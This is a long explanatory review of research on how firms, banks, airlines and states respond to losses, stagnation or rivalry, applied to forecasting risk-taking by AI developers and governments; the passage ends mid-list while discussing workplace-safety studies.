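# Forecasting how AI developers and governments respond to economic stagnation, losses or rivalry

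## What is being forecast, and the theories that disagree about it

Companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI), and governments that fund it, regulate it or compete over it, may face slowing growth, a shortage of money or a competitor pulling ahead. Forecasting their response means estimating whether they will take more risk or less. Most of the relevant research predates today's AI industry. It comes from psychologists who offered people gambles, management scholars who followed firms after a bad year, and historians and political scientists who study states in decline.

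The answer affects how urgently legislators need to act. A legislator who expects a company short of money to cut its testing has reason to write rules before the money runs short, while one who expects the company to slow down has less reason to hurry. Bad news could lead to either response. If a laboratory learns that a rival's new model is better than its own, its directors may decide that caution would now guarantee defeat, and release their next model early. They may instead decide that the laboratory is now less able to recover from a mistake, and hold the model back. Both decisions are reasonable, and each has a body of theory behind it.

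### Pressures and responses

Pressure is a worsening of an actor's position, and it takes three forms. Stagnation means that growth slows, losses mean that money or standing shrinks, and rivalry means that a competitor gains, which can happen even while the actor is doing better than ever. The three often occur together, but each can occur without the others. For example, a company whose revenue rises by a third after years of doubling is stagnating even though it has lost nothing.

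Whether its directors see that as failure depends on what they compare it with. Management scholars use the term "aspiration level" for the result an actor treats as success. *Disentangling Risk and Change* (Kacperczyk, Beckman and Moliterno, 2014) traces it to the firm's own past results and those of comparable firms. The company in the example is prospering if its result is measured against zero, but failing if it is measured against last year's growth or a rival that is still doubling.

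A company can respond by changing how fast it releases products, how much it spends, and how much safety work it does (testing, safeguards and delays intended to lower the chance of harm). A government can change its spending or regulation, or use force. A response is aggressive if it takes more risk than before on a named dimension, such as spending or release speed, and cautious if it takes less. The same actor can be aggressive on one dimension and cautious on another in the same month.

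"The company will become more aggressive" is too vague to be a forecast. A developer might lose its lead in March, freeze hiring in April and release a model in May after half the usual testing. It would have become more cautious about spending but more aggressive on safety, so forecasters who predicted "aggressive" and "cautious" in March could both claim success. A forecast also needs to name the actor, because a chief executive, a board and investors may want different things, as may a president and a legislature. It needs a date because a firm that is cautious in one quarter may take risks in the next. A usable question would be "If the company releases its next flagship model before 30 June, will it have spent fewer weeks testing it than it spent testing the last one?"

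Change is also distinct from risk, which Kacperczyk and colleagues define as variation in the possible outcomes. They object that management research has tended to treat every change as risky. A firm that swaps one commodity supplier for another takes almost no risk. In a fast-moving market, a firm can raise its risk by not changing. A new strategy at a struggling AI company is therefore weak evidence, on its own, that the company is gambling.

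### Prospect theory and the sure loss

The best-known reason to expect people facing losses to gamble comes from prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979. In this theory, people judge an outcome as a gain or loss from a reference point, rather than by their resulting total wealth, and a loss hurts more than an equal gain pleases. People gamble because each further unit of loss hurts less than the one before. Someone who already faces a loss of 500 minds the next 500 less, so they will risk losing 1,000 for a chance of losing nothing.

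Tversky and Kahneman (1992) estimated the theory's parameters by having 25 graduate students from Berkeley and Stanford choose repeatedly between gambles and sure amounts. For the median student, a gain of size x had the value x^0.88, and a loss of size x had the value −2.25 × x^0.88. The exponent of 0.88 makes sensitivity fade as amounts grow, and the factor of 2.25 gives losses more weight than gains.

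Someone choosing between a certain loss of 500 and an even chance of losing either 1,000 or nothing faces an expected loss of 500 either way. The certain loss has a value of −2.25 × 500^0.88, or about −534. A loss of 1,000 has a value of about −982, and half of that is −491. Because −491 is less negative than −534, the theory predicts that the person will gamble. Preferring a gamble to a certain loss of the same expected size is called risk-seeking in losses.

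The calculation so far uses the actual probabilities. In the full theory people weigh probabilities unevenly, and for the median student an even chance of a loss has a weight of about 0.45. That changes the gamble's value to about −446, which makes it more tempting still. But people give small chances too much weight, which reverses the prediction. Suppose the choice is between a sure loss of 50 and a 5% chance of losing 1,000. The 5% chance has a weight of about 0.11, so the gamble is worth about −109 and the sure loss −70. The person therefore accepts the sure loss to avoid the risk, as buyers of insurance do. The students' answers fit this pattern. Their median answers equated a 5% chance of losing $100 with a certain loss of $8, and a 95% chance with a certain loss of only $84. The whole pattern, including its mirror image for gains, appeared in 22 of the 25 students.

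Even in the situations it was designed to explain, the theory predicts that those facing losses will gamble only in some cases. A developer that expects almost certainly to lose its market would take a long shot, while one that sees a small chance of a ruinous accident would pay for safety work. The same company can be in both situations at once.

The result also depends on the details of the example. If the gamble is changed to an even chance of losing 1,500 or gaining 500, the expected loss is still 500. But with unweighted probabilities the gamble is now worth about −583 and the sure loss about −534, so the director prefers the sure loss. (With weighted probabilities the two are nearly tied, at −537 and −534.) The preference also changes if the sums of money stay as they were in the original example but the reference point moves. A director who has already written off the full 1,000 sees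 a choice between a sure gain of 500, worth about 237, and an even chance of gaining 1,000, worth about 218, and takes the sure gain.

*Some Problems in Using Prospect Theory to Explain Strategic Management Issues* (Bromiley and Rau, 2022) emphasizes both difficulties. Bromiley and Rau looked at 21 heavily cited studies of company strategy and found that hardly any considered gambles with outcomes on both sides of the reference point. They argue that most risky business decisions are gambles of this kind, for which the theory predicts strong caution. Tversky and Kahneman's student subjects would accept an even chance of losing $100 only if they could otherwise gain about $202. Prospect theory also doesn't explain where the reference point lies. Experimenters set it through the wording of their questions, but nobody does that for a board of directors.

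### Search below the aspiration level

Researchers who need a reference point for a firm often borrow one from the behavioural theory of the firm, which Richard Cyert and James March set out in 1963. In this theory, a firm compares its results with its aspiration level. If the results fall short, managers look for a change that will close the gap, a process Cyert and March named problemistic search, and the firm makes the change they find. Managers look close to the problem first and prefer simple remedies that work soon. On this account, a developer whose model trails at programming would begin by working on programming rather than by staking the company's future on an untried design.

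The aspiration level also changes. A run of good results raises it, and Bromiley and Rau expect a firm that sees only bad options to lower it while searching more widely. The pressure from a shortfall can therefore fade even if results don't improve. For example, a company that has trailed for two years may stop treating second place as failure, so a forecaster would need to know how long ago the shortfall began.

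Cyert and March made no claim about risk in their propositions on organisational change. Kacperczyk and colleagues recount that later scholars added one by treating a result below the aspiration level as a loss in Kahneman and Tversky's sense. This made the theory look like a second, independent argument that organisations take risks under pressure. The original theory supports only the claim that a shortfall should lead an organisation to search for solutions and make changes, some of which may be quite safe.

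### Threat rigidity

Threat rigidity, a theory Barry Staw, Lance Sandelands and Jane Dutton put forward in 1981, predicts nearly the opposite of the gamble. It holds that organisations under threat take in less information, move decisions towards the top, and fall back on familiar routines. Staw and his colleagues defined a threat as an event or circumstance in which people see harm coming to their vital interests, according to Amabile and Conti's (1999) study of a company that was cutting its workforce.

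A laboratory that responds rigidly keeps to its existing routines, which may or may not be cautious. One that routinely tests each model for months would keep doing so, but one that routinely releases something every few weeks would keep releasing, although this may have become more dangerous under the new conditions. The forecast then depends on the laboratory's habits before the trouble started, which an outsider can at least look up.

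Experimental support for the effect is recent and rather thin. Zürn, Buder and Unfried (2024) report two online experiments, each with 150 American participants, in a draft working paper, *Market disruption, innovation, and uncertainty*. Participants read six short business cases, three written as threats and three as opportunities, and decided for each case whether the company should innovate. In the first experiment, they chose innovation in 65% of the threats and 72% of the opportunities. In the second, which asked participants just beforehand how much they would regret a failed innovation, the figures were 58% and 77%.

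The participants were members of the public, and the companies were invented. The study compared bad news with good news and had no neutral case, so some of the gap may come from opportunities making people bolder. A majority chose to innovate even under threat, so the threat at most made that choice less likely.

Zürn and colleagues suggest why the two theories seem to clash. Threats may well lead people to seek risk, but may also change which option they consider risky. Participants judged innovation the more uncertain course in 74% of the opportunities and 66% of the threats, so some of them saw doing nothing as the riskier choice when threatened. This can explain only part of the clash, because innovation still seemed riskier in most of the threats. The suggestion also applies to AI. A director who thinks a delayed release would mean certain irrelevance and one who thinks it would only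 reduce revenue somewhat may have the same appetite for risk but vote differently.

George, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2006) reconcile prospect theory and threat rigidity differently in *Cognitive Underpinnings of Institutional Persistence and Change*. They propose that organisations respond to a threat to resources, such as money, with unconventional action, as prospect theory suggests, and to a threat to control with conventional action, as threat rigidity suggests. In one of their examples, a university facing a loss of funding took up new budgeting practices. In another, activist organisations adopted conventional structures to keep control. For an AI company, falling revenue would count mainly as a threat to resources, and a regulator's power to block releases mainly as a threat to control.

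The idea is reasonable, but George and colleagues argue for it from earlier studies and do not test it themselves. It is also hard to apply, because many events pose both threats, and managers' ratings of the two in earlier research correlated at between 0.50 and 0.56. Where leaders cannot tell which threat they face, George and colleagues expect them to respond to both at once, with substantive actions that go one way and symbolic ones that go another. A public promise of restraint from a company under pressure would then be weak evidence of what its engineers are doing.

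Researchers have used the theory for more than forty years without settling when rigidity appears. DeBode, Mazzei and colleagues (2025) reviewed the literature in *Old Habits Die Hard* and found the theory popular but loosely applied and little developed. They ask researchers to clarify which threats produce rigid responses and under what conditions, which a forecaster would also want to know.

### Target or survival

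March, the co-author of the 1963 theory, later studied how managers think about risk. In *Managerial Perspectives on Risk and Risk Taking*, he and Zur Shapira (1987) concluded that managers are quite insensitive to probability estimates, that their decisions depend heavily on which performance targets hold their attention, and that they distinguish sharply between taking risks and gambling. As George and colleagues describe March and Shapira's interviews, the managers thought risk was easier to justify after a missed target, and also when ample assets made them confident of staying in control. These beliefs conflict for a failing company, which has missed its target but is short of assets.

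March and Shapira addressed this problem by proposing that managers shift their attention between two reference points, the aspiration level and the point at which the organisation ceases to survive. A manager who is below target will take risks when focused on reaching the target, but avoid them when focused on the possibility of ruin. The theory is consistent with both of the laboratory's responses in the opening example, but using it to forecast requires knowing which reference point the directors are focused on.

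Ross (2021), in *Aspirations or survival*, tested the idea in four randomised studies. When participants focused on the aspiration level, they chose the risky option more often when they were below it than above it. When they focused on survival, the effect reversed. When resources were scarce, participants who focused on the aspiration level took more risk than those who focused on survival, and the gap widened as resources became scarcer.

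That last result is a problem for forecasting because it implies that the response depends most on attention when the actor is closest to failure, which is when an outsider most wants a prediction. Ross's studies support the claim that attention affects choices, but they don't establish what shifts the attention of a board whose company is both behind a rival and running out of cash. Speeches, internal memos and board meeting agendas might show where the board's attention is, if a forecaster could see them in time.

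### From one person to a company or a state

Prospect theory describes how an individual chooses when given a list of outcomes and their probabilities. Companies and governments make decisions in groups and rarely have such a list. Kacperczyk and colleagues point out that scholars have assumed, without testing it, that the mechanism that makes a person take risks also makes an organisation change course.

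Bromiley and Rau collect the reasons for doubt. Discussion can push a group to a more extreme position than its members held, in either direction. The direction may depend on how the group understands its job, with groups that set out to estimate the chance of success tending towards pessimism and groups that ask how much risk is acceptable tending towards boldness. Probabilities are also a problem because most strategic decisions involve uncertainty in the economist Frank Knight's sense, where nobody can name all the outcomes, let alone their odds. A decision about releasing an AI model with unfamiliar abilities surely involves this kind of uncertainty.

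A subtler objection is that incentives can produce the predicted behaviour without the predicted psychology. Many firms punish a manager for missing a target far more than they reward one for beating it by a wide margin, so a manager slightly below target has a sound reason to take a chance, even without any bias. Incentives are stronger still in gambling for resurrection, in which an actor takes a bad bet because it would keep the winnings while others would bear most of the loss. Risk-taking caused by a general human response to losses should appear wherever there are losses, but if a bonus scheme or an ownership structure causes it, it should appear only where those exist, and a new contract could remove it.

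Some of the differences between levels appear in data on investment funds. Kacperczyk and colleagues studied 3,225 American mutual funds between 1980 and 2006. Managers whose funds trailed others inside the same firm took more risk, apparently because they feared for their jobs. Managers whose funds trailed outside competitors made changes that did not necessarily involve risk. Fund management is very different from building AI, but this result conflicts with the common intuition that falling behind competitors leads to risk-taking.

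Prospect theory can still be useful for companies. Bromiley and Rau think it fits best where one person decides and the reference point is clear, as in a young firm run by its founder. They add that a chief executive whose job is in doubt will probably treat keeping the job as the reference point. Some AI developers may fit this description, but a large corporation with committees, outside investors and several product lines does not.

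Prospect theory is even harder to apply to states. A finance ministry may compare this year's growth with last year's while the defence ministry compares its forces with a rival's, so the government may have no single reference point. Elections and changes of leader can replace the decision-maker during the response. A war or an industrial programme can also leave the country better or worse off than before, which makes it a mixed gamble, the kind the theory predicts people will avoid. A forecaster can still use the theory when the leader and the choice are both known. Some theories of war and decline instead rest on a leader's calculation that the odds will be worse later, which requires no taste for risk.

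For an actor that does behave like a single decision-maker, the predictions compare as follows.

| Theory | Slight shortfall | Severe shortfall | Threat to survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prospect theory | Caution if the gamble could end in gain or loss; a gamble if every outcome is a loss or break-even and the loss is likely | A gamble, if it offers a way back to the reference point | No separate survival point; caution if ruin is unlikely, and closer to threat rigidity when loss and uncertainty are extreme |
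| Behavioural theory of the firm | Search close to the problem; small changes, not necessarily risky | Wider search and, in time, a lower aspiration level | No separate prediction |
| Threat rigidity | Little effect, unless leaders see harm to vital interests | Narrower attention, central control, familiar routines | The same response, whether the routines are safe or dangerous |
| March and Shapira | More risk, if attention is on the target | More risk with attention on the target, less with attention on survival | Less risk if attention shifts to survival; more if it stays on the target |

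## Firms that missed their targets, and savings banks that were already insolvent

Shipbuilding is a good industry for studying how much risk companies take after a bad year. A shipyard is expensive, has few other uses and cannot move, so a company that enlarges one is betting on orders it doesn't yet have. Audia and Greve (2006), in *Less Likely to Fail*, used such decisions to test whether poor results make firms take more risk or less. They found only six earlier studies that showed an effect when performance was below the aspiration level, meaning the firm's target. As results worsened, firms took more risk in four of these studies and, contrary to the researchers' predictions, less in the other two.

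Audia and Greve suspected that a firm's response to poor results depends on its resources. They started from March and Shapira's idea that managers watch either their target or the point of failure, and added that managers watch whichever is closer. A large firm can survive many bad years, so its managers see a poor result as a gap to close, while managers of a small firm see the same result as a step towards bankruptcy. Audia and Greve therefore predicted that large firms would expand after bad years and small ones would hold back.

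### Eleven shipbuilders

The sample was 11 Japanese shipbuilders listed on the Tokyo and Osaka stock exchanges between 1974 and 1995, with 178 yearly observations. The largest, Mitsubishi, had up to 78,104 employees, and the smallest, Naikai, had fewer than 600. Audia and Greve first measured risk-taking by the year's growth in the value of a firm's machinery. They also used a broader measure that combined machinery, other fixed assets and the workforce. The firms could not easily shrink their workforces because they guaranteed lifetime employment.

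A firm's shortfall was measured by subtracting an aspiration level from its return on equity (profit as a share of the shareholders' capital) or its return on assets. The aspiration level was either the average result of the other firms that year or a weighted average of the firm's own past results, with weights chosen to fit the data. For return on equity, the new aspiration level gave a weight of 10% to the previous one and 90% to the latest result. A firm that aspired to 10% and earned 4% would therefore aspire to 4.6% the next time (0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 4), and a second year at 4% would fall only 0.6 percentage points short. If those weights are right, most of the pressure from a bad year is gone within about a year.

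When Audia and Greve treated all firms alike, shortfalls had no clear effect on machinery, because small and large firms reacted in opposite ways. When they let the effect vary with firm size, they estimated that a return on equity ten percentage points further below the firm's own aspiration level went with about 7% less machinery at the smallest firm and about 31% more at the largest. On the broader measure, small firms again cut back. Large firms expanded after a poor return on equity but showed no clear reaction to a poor return on assets, so the evidence that small firms become cautious is stronger than the evidence that large ones become bold.

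The difference between small and large firms remained after Audia and Greve controlled for cash flow from operations, which counts against the simpler explanation that small firms had run out of cash. They also found evidence that expansion was more dangerous for small firms. It significantly raised their debts and the share of their cash that went on interest, and had no such effect at large firms.

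In Audia and Greve's study, falling behind other shipbuilders had no significant effect on expansion. They suggest that managers thought their yards too different to compare, since Greve had earlier found that rivals' results strongly affected radio stations, which are more alike. AI developers may be more like the radio stations because they publish scores on the same tests, but that is a guess. Greve had also found that shipbuilders with poor results spent more on research but did not launch more innovations. A forecaster who sees a struggling company's research budget rise would therefore be wrong to assume that riskier products will soon follow.

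Eleven firms are a small sample for drawing any general rule, and the estimate for the largest firms depends on very few of them. Audia and Greve also left out 12 unlisted builders whose accounts they could not obtain, and two of those builders failed during the period. A shipbuilder with 600 employees is small for that industry, but it would not be considered small in others.

### New firms in Sweden

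Data on 23,286 new Swedish firms, including companies far smaller than Naikai, show the same pattern as the shipbuilding data, in a sample about 2,000 times as large. When results fell short, new and small firms reduced their organic growth (growth from their own business rather than from acquisitions), while larger and older firms increased theirs.

Wennberg, Delmar and McKelvie (2016), in *Variable risk preferences in new firm growth and survival*, followed 14,760 new Swedish professional-services firms for up to eight years. Most began with fewer than two employees, and 48% closed during the study. Wennberg and colleagues conclude that the youngest and smallest ventures grew when results were above their aspiration level, while older and larger ones grew when results were below it. Their published coefficients don't fully match that conclusion, because they show young ventures hiring more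 after a shortfall as well as after a success, with both reactions fading with age.

Their results for ventures close to failure are clearer and don't show the caution seen in the shipbuilders. Such ventures were about 59% more likely to close than others, but those that stayed open tended to add employees, and this tendency strengthened as the ventures aged. Wennberg and colleagues attribute it partly to escalation of commitment, which means persisting with a losing course because of what one has already put into it. The difference from the shipbuilders may also arise because hiring a consultant is a much smaller and more reversible decision than enlarging a shipyard. A forecaster should expect a wide range of outcomes for a nearly bankrupt young firm, with closure and expansion both more likely than usual.

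### Wanting to gamble and being able to

A firm in serious trouble may want to take a large risk but lack the resources to do so. Ref, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Motivation and Ability*, argue that researchers have disagreed for so long partly because they did not separate the motivation to take risks from the ability to take them. They propose that motivation grows and ability shrinks as results fall further below the aspiration level, so firms should take the most risk when results are moderately below that level. They report support for this from experiments and company data.

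Suppose a firm with 500 in reserve stakes 25% of it, or 125. If its reserve falls to 400 and it stakes 35%, it risks 140. When only 50 remains, even a 45% stake is just 22.5. The firm has become steadily more willing to gamble, but an outsider who saw only the amounts staked would conclude that it had become bolder and then more cautious.

The supplement to *Motivation and Ability* describes three experiments in which people with management experience decided what share of a firm's money to put into a risky initiative. In one experiment, 200 participants each had $300,000 to allocate, with targets ranging from $315,000 to $800,000. Those further below target staked a larger share. In another, participants staked 24% on average when they were 10% below target and 36% when they were 50% below. Whether the firm had $180,000 or $900,000 made no difference on its own, although the shortfall had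 a somewhat larger effect in the richer firms. Having less money therefore did not make participants less willing to take risks, which supports the claim that poor firms lack the means rather than the willingness.

Participants differed widely from one another, which the averages don't show. In the last experiment, 289 participants each made decisions for five firms, from slightly below target to almost out of money. As the shortfall grew from slight to substantial, about 19% of participants took steadily more risk, 8% took steadily less, 33% took more at first and then less, and 15% did the reverse. The remaining quarter fitted none of these patterns. For the firm on the edge of failure, people in those four groups were almost evenly split, with about 45% raising the stake and about 41% lowering it, even though they all had the same information and no colleagues to persuade. Forecasting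 what a particular chief executive will do with three months' cash left would therefore require knowing a good deal about that person.

A similarly named article, *Motivation and Ability?*, gives a competing explanation. It studies radical inventions by established companies that work in several technologies, and argues that motivation itself peaks when results are moderately below the aspiration level and weakens as they fall further. The two accounts predict the same behaviour in most years, but they differ when an investor rescues a failing company. If Ref and colleagues are right, the company will use the new money to take risks it already wanted to take. If its motivation has already faded, it may well spend the money cautiously.

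### What 205 studies have in common

*Unfinished business* (2023) combines 205 studies of how organisations respond to their results, covering about 3.4 million yearly observations of firms. On average, organisations responded more the further they fell below their aspiration level. But the correlation was only −0.076, so the size of the shortfall accounts for about 0.6% of the variation in what firms did. Knowing only that a company had missed its target would therefore give a forecaster almost no help in predicting its next move. The responses included searching for solutions, changing strategy and spending on research as well as taking risks, so the correlation is not an estimate of risk-taking alone.

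Who is in charge may explain some of the variation. The average response was weaker in studies that took account of a chief executive's time in the job than in those that did not (−0.059 against −0.110), and stronger in studies that took account of the executive's specialist knowledge or education (−0.166 against −0.078). The proposed explanation is that experience in the job makes executives overconfident and slow to accept bad news. This evidence is rather indirect, because it compares studies that included a variable with studies that left it out, rather than experienced executives with inexperienced ones.

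The finding on pay has the same weakness. Studies that included bonuses, share options or ownership found no stronger response to shortfalls than studies that did not. This is weak evidence that incentives matter little when a company is failing, because most of the 205 studies concern large listed companies, many of them American, whose executives tend to have broadly similar contracts and whose shareholders still have something to lose. To see what incentives can do, we need to look at companies whose owners had nothing left to lose.

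### The arithmetic of an insolvent bank

Suppose an insolvent bank has assets worth 90 and owes its depositors 100. If the authorities close it today, the owners get nothing, and the government fund that insures the deposits pays the missing 10. Now suppose the authorities let the bank stay open, and it finds an investment with a 10% chance of raising its assets to 150 and a 90% chance of reducing them to 60.

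| | Close today | Gamble succeeds (10%) | Gamble fails (90%) | Expected result of the gamble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assets | 90 | 150 | 60 | 69 |
| Depositors receive | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Owners receive | 0 | 50 | 0 | 5 |
| Insurance fund pays | 10 | 0 | 40 | 36 |

The investment cuts the bank's expected value by 21, from 90 to 69. The owners' expected stake still rises from 0 to 5, because they keep any value above 100 and the insurance fund covers any shortfall below it. The fund's expected bill rises by 26, which is the owners' gain of 5 plus the 21 lost. An owner who considers only expected money will therefore take the bet, which is known as gambling for resurrection.

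A healthy bank would refuse the same gamble. If the bank had assets of 130, the owners' stake would be 30. A 10% chance of gaining 60 and a 90% chance of losing 30 would leave them with either 90 or nothing, an average of 9. The owners gain on average only if their stake is below about 6.7, which can happen while the bank is still solvent. The exact threshold depends on the gamble, but there will generally be one.

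Uninsured depositors would get 90 if the bank closed today but can expect only 64 if it gambles, so they would try to stop the gamble by withdrawing their money at the first rumour. Insured depositors have no reason to watch the bank. A regulator could discourage the gamble instead by requiring the owners to put in 10 of their own money before the bank could continue. The owners would then be paying 10 for an expected return of 6, so they would do better to give the bank up.

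The limit on ability that Ref and colleagues describe also doesn't apply to insolvent savings banks. A manufacturer that has lost its reserves has little to gamble with, but an insolvent bank with insured deposits can offer a slightly higher interest rate to attract new money from people who don't care whether it survives. In the early 1980s, hundreds of US savings institutions stayed open below the point of failure. Audia and Greve considered only firms above that point because they reasonably assumed that firms below it close.

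### The savings and loan crisis

Savings and loan associations, also called thrifts, took deposits and lent the money to home buyers. The economist George Benston describes how rising interest rates made them insolvent. Before 1982 most of their assets were long-term mortgages at fixed rates, while depositors could withdraw their money or demand a better rate at short notice. Between 1979 and 1981 rates on new thirty-year mortgages rose above 18%, and old mortgages at lower rates lost much of their value. At a market rate of 15%, for example, thirty years of payments on an 8% loan of $100 are worth only about $58. Thrifts did not have to record such losses until they sold the loans, so nobody knew exactly how many were insolvent.

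Even in the official accounts, the industry's tangible net worth (assets minus debts, excluding intangibles such as goodwill) fell from 5.3% of assets in 1980 to 0.5% in 1982, according to the FDIC, the federal agency that insures American bank deposits. At the end of 1982, 415 thrifts with combined assets of $220 billion were insolvent on this measure. On the figures in the worked example, an owner with a 0.5% stake has as much reason to gamble as one with no stake.

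Regulators left most of the insolvent thrifts open. They lowered the amount of capital that thrifts had to hold, often failed to enforce even the lower requirement, and allowed thrifts to make more loans outside the mortgage market. They hoped the industry would recover, which was plausible because a fall in interest rates would restore the value of old mortgages. Waiting also suited them, because closing a thrift meant paying its depositors, and the Federal Savings and Loan Insurance Corporation (FSLIC), which insured them, was short of money. Much like the owners, the regulators postponed a certain loss for a chance of avoiding it.

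Only 13% of the 300 largest thrifts recovered in the decade to the end of 1989. Those that would recover and those that would fail were run in much the same way in the early 1980s, until the middle of the decade, when the survivors kept risk to a minimum and the others pursued fast, risky growth. Managers of the failed thrifts showed no sign of having spent more on perks for themselves, so simple looting does not explain the difference.

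These facts fit the claim that insolvent thrifts gambled, but they sort thrifts by how they ended up, and risky strategies will be more common among failures even if desperation played no part in choosing them. A forecaster in 1982 could have predicted that many thrifts would take more risk, because the accounts identified hundreds whose owners stood to gain from bad bets, and new rules had made such bets easier to place. Predicting what a particular thrift would do was much harder, since they all faced similar incentives and did not yet behave differently.

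The delay was expensive. A national commission later estimated that closing the insolvent thrifts in early 1983 would have cost about $25 billion. The FDIC puts the eventual cost of the crisis at about $160 billion, but that includes thrifts that were still solvent in 1983, so comparing the two figures overstates the cost of waiting. *Capital forbearance and thrifts* makes a fairer comparison, between the estimated cost of resolving the insolvencies of the 996 institutions that failed to meet capital standards at the end of the 1970s and the actual and projected cost of resolving them later. Waiting was significantly more expensive in direct costs alone.

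*Ex ante risk and ex post collapse of S&Ls in the 1980s* reports that the FSLIC spent about $55 billion between 1980 and 1989 on 546 failed thrifts. The FSLIC then became insolvent, and the government replaced it with the Resolution Trust Corporation, which dealt with another 602 thrifts by February 1992. The change in policy seems to have discouraged thrifts from taking risks, because they now had less reason to expect a rescue.

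### Distressed banks that did not gamble

*Do Distressed Banks Really Gamble for Resurrection?* (Ben-David, Palvia and Stulz, 2019, revised December 2025) found that financially distressed banks in 1985–1994 and 2005–2014 did not generally gamble for resurrection. They reduced their borrowing and risk, slowed the growth of their assets and loans, cut dividends and issued new shares. The savings and loan crisis is the standard example of such gambling, and it has encouraged a belief that banks in trouble generally behave this way.

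This is strong evidence against a general rule, particularly because capital requirements and enforcement differed between the two periods, so the strict rules of one cannot by themselves explain caution in both. The finding can still be reconciled with the thrifts' behavior. Some distressed banks are in much worse condition than others, and a bank that can sell new shares has persuaded investors that it has a future. In the worked example, its owners would be above the switching point, where the gamble costs them money. The thrifts of 1982 had fallen below that point, and their regulators were then relaxing the rules. If this reading is right, gambling for resurrection does happen, but only under an unusual combination of conditions, and a forecaster should not expect it merely because a company is in trouble.

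Ownership may be one of the conditions. Some thrifts are mutuals, which have no outside shareholders to profit from a successful bet. Before the American housing bust of the late 2000s, mutuals increased their risk less than thrifts with shareholders did. Far fewer of them failed during the bust, even after allowing for local economic conditions and other differences between the two groups. This suggests that risk-taking depends on who would keep the gains, but it isn't direct evidence about desperation, because the thrifts were not yet in trouble when they took the risks.

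### Reserves, losses and the power to refuse

Small shipbuilders had few reserves and became cautious, while the thrifts had even fewer and many became reckless. The difference was whose money would be lost if the bet failed. A forecaster therefore has to establish who bears the loss before interpreting a figure for reserves. If a company risks its own capital, thin reserves suggest caution, and in any case limit the size of the bet. If it risks money from lenders or the public and nobody is watching it closely, thin reserves make a gamble more likely.

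Distance from failure is hard to use in forecasts because accounts may conceal it, as they did at the thrifts, and it can change quickly if an investor steps in. It is probably most useful for companies that are moderately short of their target and still have money, because theory and evidence agree most closely that these companies will take more risk. Close to failure, the managers in the experiment split almost evenly, and new Swedish firms became more likely both to close and to expand.

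The last factor is whether creditors or regulators can stop a bet. They can do so only if they know about it, have the authority to block it and can bear the consequences. The savings banks' regulators had plenty of authority, but the insurance fund could not pay for the closures. An investor who pays in instalments can stop a bet more easily, because withholding the next payment costs nothing up front. AI companies now have very large debts and commitments, and their lenders have a similar interest in watching how the money is spent.

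Those lenders have much less reason to watch how the models are tested. If an AI system causes damage of 1,000 and its developer is worth 20, the developer and its investors lose at most 20 and everyone else bears the rest. As the developer's value falls towards zero, so does the amount they can lose. A failing developer therefore has the same incentive to take risks with safety as an insolvent bank has to gamble with money, even when creditors have stopped every financial gamble. It might cut its spending on data centres and its testing in the same month.

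## Airlines, factories and Boeing: safety work when money or time is short

A failing company's staff, customers, insurers and regulators all have reasons to stop it from neglecting safety. American airlines are a good test of whether they succeed, because airlines must publish their accounts even when privately owned, and accidents are hard to hide. Researchers can therefore compare airlines' finances with their accident records over decades.

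### Airline profits and accidents

Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, followed 35 large US passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986. She compared each airline's operating margin (profit before interest and tax, as a share of revenue) in one year with its accidents in the next. She counted an event as an accident if it involved a death, a serious injury or substantial damage to an aircraft. The average airline had only about 1.3 accidents a year, so she used a statistical model for rare events. She controlled for the number and length of flights, the airline's experience, foreign and Alaskan routes, and industry-wide changes in safety.

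A margin 7.6 percentage points higher was associated with about 7.4% fewer accidents the following year. At the accident rates of the early and mid-1980s, that is a fall from 3.42 to 3.17 accidents per million departures. The estimate narrowly misses the usual standard for statistical significance, but it became larger and more precise when Rose compared each airline only with itself in other years. This comparison helps to rule out the possibility that profitable airlines have fewer accidents only because they are better managed, since lasting differences in management cannot explain why the same airline had more accidents after its less profitable years.

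The effect was strongest at small airlines, where the same rise in margin went with roughly 16% to 21% fewer accidents. Large airlines showed no clear effect. Accidents are too rare to confirm that size matters, but Rose found a clear difference between small and large airlines in reported incidents, which are hazards that end without serious harm. Among 26 airlines between 1981 and 1986, each extra percentage point of margin went with 4% to 8% fewer reported incidents at small airlines. At large airlines, reported incidents rose with profits. Rose notes that safety-conscious airlines may report more of their incidents, so the rise at large airlines may reflect better reporting rather than more danger. Ranking AI developers by the incidents they disclose has the same problem, since a developer that discloses more may just be reporting better.

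Small shipbuilders held back from expanding after bad years, while small airlines became more dangerous. Both reactions make sense for a firm trying to save cash, since postponing a new shipyard or postponing maintenance cuts spending.

Peter Madsen's 2013 study found that airlines were most likely to have accidents when their profits were very close to a target based on their recent past, according to his university, BYU. The study covered 133 US airlines and 915 accidents between 1990 and 2007. For every 10% that profits differed from the target, in either direction, the likelihood of an accident fell by 7%, which complicates the idea that financially weak airlines are unsafe. The same pattern appeared in 5,829 less serious incidents.

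According to Madsen, an airline with a target margin of 5% becomes more dangerous if its margin falls from 12% to 6%, but safer if it falls from 4% to −6%. A researcher who fits a straight line through such data will find that profits improve safety if most of the airlines are above target, and that they reduce it if most are below. Madsen thinks this is why earlier studies contradicted one another. It could also explain why his results differ from Rose's, although the two used different periods and airlines.

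The reason the danger peaks at the target is less certain. Madsen suggests that people take risks to reach a goal without noticing. Small savings can also close a small gap but not a large one, so the temptation to skimp may fade when the target is out of reach. Another possible reason, from March and Shapira's theory, is that managers far below target start thinking about survival. Regulators may also watch an obviously failing airline more closely. Madsen expects the same pattern in mining and nuclear power, but he had no data from those industries. If it also holds for AI developers, one that is two weeks behind its release date may be a greater worry than one that is six months behind.

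Insolvent companies may be an exception. Dionne and colleagues (1997) found some evidence that debt affected the likelihood of airline accidents, but only at airlines whose debts exceeded their assets. The owners of such airlines have nothing left to lose, like the owners of the insolvent savings banks.

### Debt, injuries and recalls

Airline accidents are so rare that studies of them can seldom separate cause from coincidence, but workplace injuries are much more common. *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (Cohn and Wardlaw, 2016) matched official American injury records for individual factories from 2002 to 2009 with the accounts of the companies that owned them. When a company's debt rose by one standard deviation (a typical amount of variation) relative to its assets, injuries rose by 5.6% the next year. Past debt predicted injuries but current and future debt did not, so it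 is less likely that injuries caused the debt.

Cohn and Wardlaw do not treat this as proof that debt causes injuries. A badly run company might both borrow too much and hurt its workers. They therefore looked for three events that changed how much cash some companies had, for reasons unrelated to safety:

- In 2004 Congress let companies bring foreign profits home at a tax rate of 5.25% instead of 35%, which gave a windfall to those with profits abroad.
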